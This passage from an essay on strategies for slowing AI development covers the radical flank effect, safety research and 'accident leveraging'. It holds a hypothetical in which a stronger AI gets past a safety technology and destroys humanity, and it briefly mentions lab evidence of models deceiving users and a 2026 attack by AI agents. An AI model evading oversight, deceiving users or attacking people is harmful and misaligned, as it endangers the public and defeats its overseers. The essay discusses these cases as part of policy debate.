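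These replies are a good defense of anyone who would admit to wanting a halt if asked, but they are less help to someone who avoids the question. Another reader gave the example of Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. A senator quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then moved on to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. When another witness objected that Altman had never named his worst fear, Altman said he most feared causing "significant harm to the world", without mentioning extinction.

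A joint statement makes it easier for employees to speak openly. An employee who calls for a slowdown alone may damage their career, but a company can't easily punish or ignore the 1,224 who signed the letter of July 2026. Still, the letter doesn't show how many signers would have preferred a halt, because it did not propose one.

It is unclear whether working inside AI companies has helped to slow AI. Amodei's call in September 2026 for a slower pace attracted attention largely because he ran Anthropic, a frontier company. But Anthropic had helped set the pace he wanted to reduce over the previous years.

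### The radical flank effect

A movement's more extreme groups can change how much support its moderate groups get. This is called the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if people blame them for what the extreme groups do.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and poured animals' blood and entrails over meat delivery trucks. The group's aims also varied, from better conditions on farms to an end to eating animals. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The second experiment used the same design with climate groups, where the radicals damaged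 oil companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

In both experiments, the moderate group got more support when the other group used radical tactics. The difference was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. If one picked a person at random from each condition, the one who had read about the radicals would support the moderates more strongly about 54% of the time. The radicals lost far more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderates by 0.24.

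Radical aims had no such effect on support for the moderates. This is a problem for campaigners who hope that demanding a pause will make audits and licences look moderate. PauseAI has a radical aim but peaceful tactics, and in these experiments that combination did little to increase support for moderate groups. However, Simpson and colleagues measured support for groups rather than policies, so an extreme policy could still make a milder one look reasonable to a politician choosing between them.

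A study of a real protest found similar but less certain results. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people before and after the blockade. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents this as a rise in support for Friends of the Earth from 50.4% to 53.7% of the population, or about two million people. The fund pays for disruptive protests, so it has an interest in the result.

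The protest probably did not cause all of that rise, because a United Nations climate conference was in the news at the same time. In Social Change Lab's data, average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the total rise of 0.06. By this rough estimate, the protest accounts for about one of the 3.3 percentage points. Even that may be too high, since people who noticed the protest may also have been following the conference.

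Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies. There were weak signs that it polarised people, with sceptics becoming slightly more opposed and supporters slightly more supportive.

Results from other experiments conflict. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, extreme protests reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax and did not increase support for a more moderate group. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) described two smaller studies, with 689 participants in total, in which extreme protests reduced support for the activists but not for their cause.

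A positive effect may not carry over to AI, because people have to know that the radicals exist and be able to tell them from the moderates. In the M25 survey, 92% said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, whereas AI safety marches draw a few hundred people. Social Change Lab itself thinks the effect may work best in large movements. The "doomer" label also encourages people to lump the groups together. The 2022 experiments were biased the other way, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast easy to see.

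Even a strong positive radical flank effect would mostly help moderates who ask for audits, incident reports and safer chatbots. Decelerationists, as the radical flank, would lose support.

### Technical safety research

Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to detect those that don't. They need money, computers and access to capable models, but not a political majority, so their work can continue whether or not a campaign for a pause succeeds.

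Carlsmith wants both technical research and restraint, and disagrees with campaigners who think the AI safety community should mostly give up technical work and push for an international ban. He expects any restraint to be imperfect and temporary, so researchers will eventually need methods that work. In the readiness model, if nobody is preparing, r is zero and a delay is worth nothing. Technical work could also save lives if no slowdown happens. Carlsmith accepts that someone who was sure humanity could survive only through a decades-long ban should concentrate on the ban, but he doesn't think anyone should be that sure.

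*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, argues that safety work can increase the danger. It lists four ways humanity might survive: science hits a barrier, people ban dangerous AI, the AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable any system that would. Most safety research supports the last two, but it may make a ban less likely by preventing the accidents that would frighten people into one.

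They illustrate this with a story in which an AI tries to destroy a small city in 2030, and a safety technology stops it. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody stops AI development. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Without the safety technology, the first AI would have destroyed the city, but the shock might have led to a ban that saved everyone else.

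Their method for estimating the risk also helps show when this argument works. Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes to survival fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure. The table gives two of their examples. Each percentage is the chance that a route succeeds if those to its left have failed.

| | Scientific barrier | Ban | Harmless goals | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
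|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone hopeful about AI's goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Someone hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |

Suppose safety research raises the chance that AI has harmless goals by 10 percentage points but makes a ban less likely. For the person in the first row, the research is worthwhile unless it removes all chance of a ban, in which case it breaks even. For the person in the second row, it does more harm than good if it cuts the chance of a ban from 30% to less than 20%. Carlsmith could therefore agree with Cappelen and colleagues on the logic and still disagree with them about what researchers should do.

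Whether safety research helps a slowdown depends largely on the kind of research. Training chatbots with people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety work, but it made them reliable enough to sell, which brought in money for stronger models. Tests that reveal dangerous behaviour are more likely to help a slowdown. If researchers show in a laboratory that a model will deceive its users, the public gets a warning without anyone dying.

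### Using accidents

Cappelen and colleagues propose "accident leveraging", which means using an accident or near-accident to build support for a ban. Campaigners would prepare in advance, since public attention may not last long. An accident could convince people that AI is dangerous. It could also help rival governments agree on a ban by giving them an obvious target, such as the capability that caused the accident.

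They think a few features make an accident more likely to lead to a ban:

- It is large. Small accidents happen more often but change fewer minds.
- An AI system clearly caused it, so people can't easily blame human error.
- The company could not have prevented it with a small change to the system.

Accidents have had very different effects on the technologies involved. The Hindenburg disaster ended passenger travel by airship. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island injured nobody but helped stall American nuclear power for decades. The effect was not permanent, as two new reactors opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. Cars kill more than a million people a year, but no country has banned them.

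The proposal also affects which laws to support. A licensing system checks a model before release to prevent accidents, whereas a liability system makes the company pay for them afterwards. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who want to use accidents may have reason to prefer liability, because it is less likely to prevent them. They would also blame the whole industry for an accident, not just the company responsible.

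Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, object that it is probably wrong to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. With about 8 billion people alive, simply counting lives would justify letting an accident kill a million of them if it reduced the chance of extinction by 0.0125 percentage points. Nobody can estimate a change that small, and people could excuse almost any atrocity by claiming one.

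Their practical objections are also strong. A company can describe a small accident as a bug it has fixed, while a very large one may come too late for anyone to control the technology. There may also be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough to win. Campaigners who did nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility when they tried to use it for their cause.

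Cappelen and colleagues reply to critics that they do not support causing accidents, or allowing them in the sense that matters morally. They want people to put more effort into what happens after an accident. This reasonably defends preparing for accidents, but it does not justify choosing a weaker law because it will prevent fewer of them.

The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that campaigners can use an accident they did nothing to encourage. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a message that starts with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the attack, and ends with future catastrophe. The message appealed to both liberals and conservatives as an argument for guardrails, but not for a ban. This is unsurprising given the three criteria above. AI clearly caused the attack, but nobody died,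 and people could easily conclude that OpenAI needed better security.

Sterri and Skjelbred would use unemployment instead of accidents. If AI replaced workers quickly enough, they argue, unions around the world might demand a ban on frontier research. They think slow job losses would not have this effect, because governments could make small concessions and workers would blame themselves for failing to retrain. They therefore suggest that, in the short run, it might make sense to speed up automation and oppose policies that ease the effects of job loss, such as a basic income.

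This is almost the reverse of Mueller's argument that workers need a slower pace to organise. The Hollywood strikes are evidence against Sterri and Skjelbred's view, since the writers walked out over AI before it had replaced many of them. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI. Their plan would also need some people to speed up automation while others organised the workers it harmed, without the public finding out that the two groups were cooperating.

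Cappelen and colleagues doubt that labour unrest would work. They know of no good example of it leading to a permanent ban on automation, although New Jersey still bans drivers from pumping their own petrol. Angry workers in America have little influence over Chinese policy, and the more an economy relies on AI, the harder AI is to give up.

### Changing who decides

Some campaigners care less about the pace of AI than about who sets it. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, founded Pull the Plug with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. The group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose perhaps 100 people by lottery, so that the members roughly resemble the population. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question over several weekends and vote. After the London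 march in February 2026, marchers held their own "assembly" in small groups, but they did not represent the public because they had chosen to come.

Earlier movements have often demanded citizens' assemblies, but these have rarely achieved much, according to Transformer. The best-known success was in Ireland, where an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017 and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised 150 citizens in 2019 that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter", but he later dropped or weakened many of them.

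Pull the Plug demands binding powers to prevent that. But a government would first have to grant the assembly those powers, and in Britain a later parliament could take them back. A British assembly could restrict Google DeepMind's work in London, but not OpenAI's in San Francisco. Binding votes would also make the random selection of members more important. If 55% of the public wanted a slowdown, there would be about a 13% chance that fewer than half of 100 randomly chosen members wanted one when the assembly began.

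A citizens' assembly could vote for or against slowing AI development, so people who disagree about AI can all support holding one, but supporters of a slowdown can't count on the result. They would also have to wait for it. In Ireland, more than two years passed between the assembly's first meeting and the change in the law. Campaigners could ask companies to pause until an assembly had reported, but that would make the proposal a demand to slow down.

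Decolonial Futures' *To the Advocates of AI Shutdown* argues that campaigns to shut AI down lack a workable theory of change. According to the collective, campaigners declare what AI is, question the ethics of anyone who uses it, try to shame those people into stopping, and assume that enough public refusal will eventually force institutions to act. The collective argues that shame mostly makes people hide their use of AI, so nobody can discuss the risks with them. It also argues that even if the public stopped using AI, companies and armed forces would keep buying it from one another.

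This is a strong criticism of campaigns that rely on boycotts and shame. It doesn't apply to campaigners who try to stop the companies directly, such as data-centre opponents who get a township to refuse permission, or PauseAI, which proposes a treaty. Their plans may fail, but they don't depend on making ChatGPT's users feel guilty.

The collective also thinks AI is a symptom of older problems, such as exploitation and overconsumption, which would continue without it. It would use some AI to help people recognise and change the habits behind those problems. Decolonial Futures asks shutdown campaigners, "What is your plan and what is your leverage". That question is at least as hard to answer for the collective, which admits that it cannot prove its approach reduces harm.
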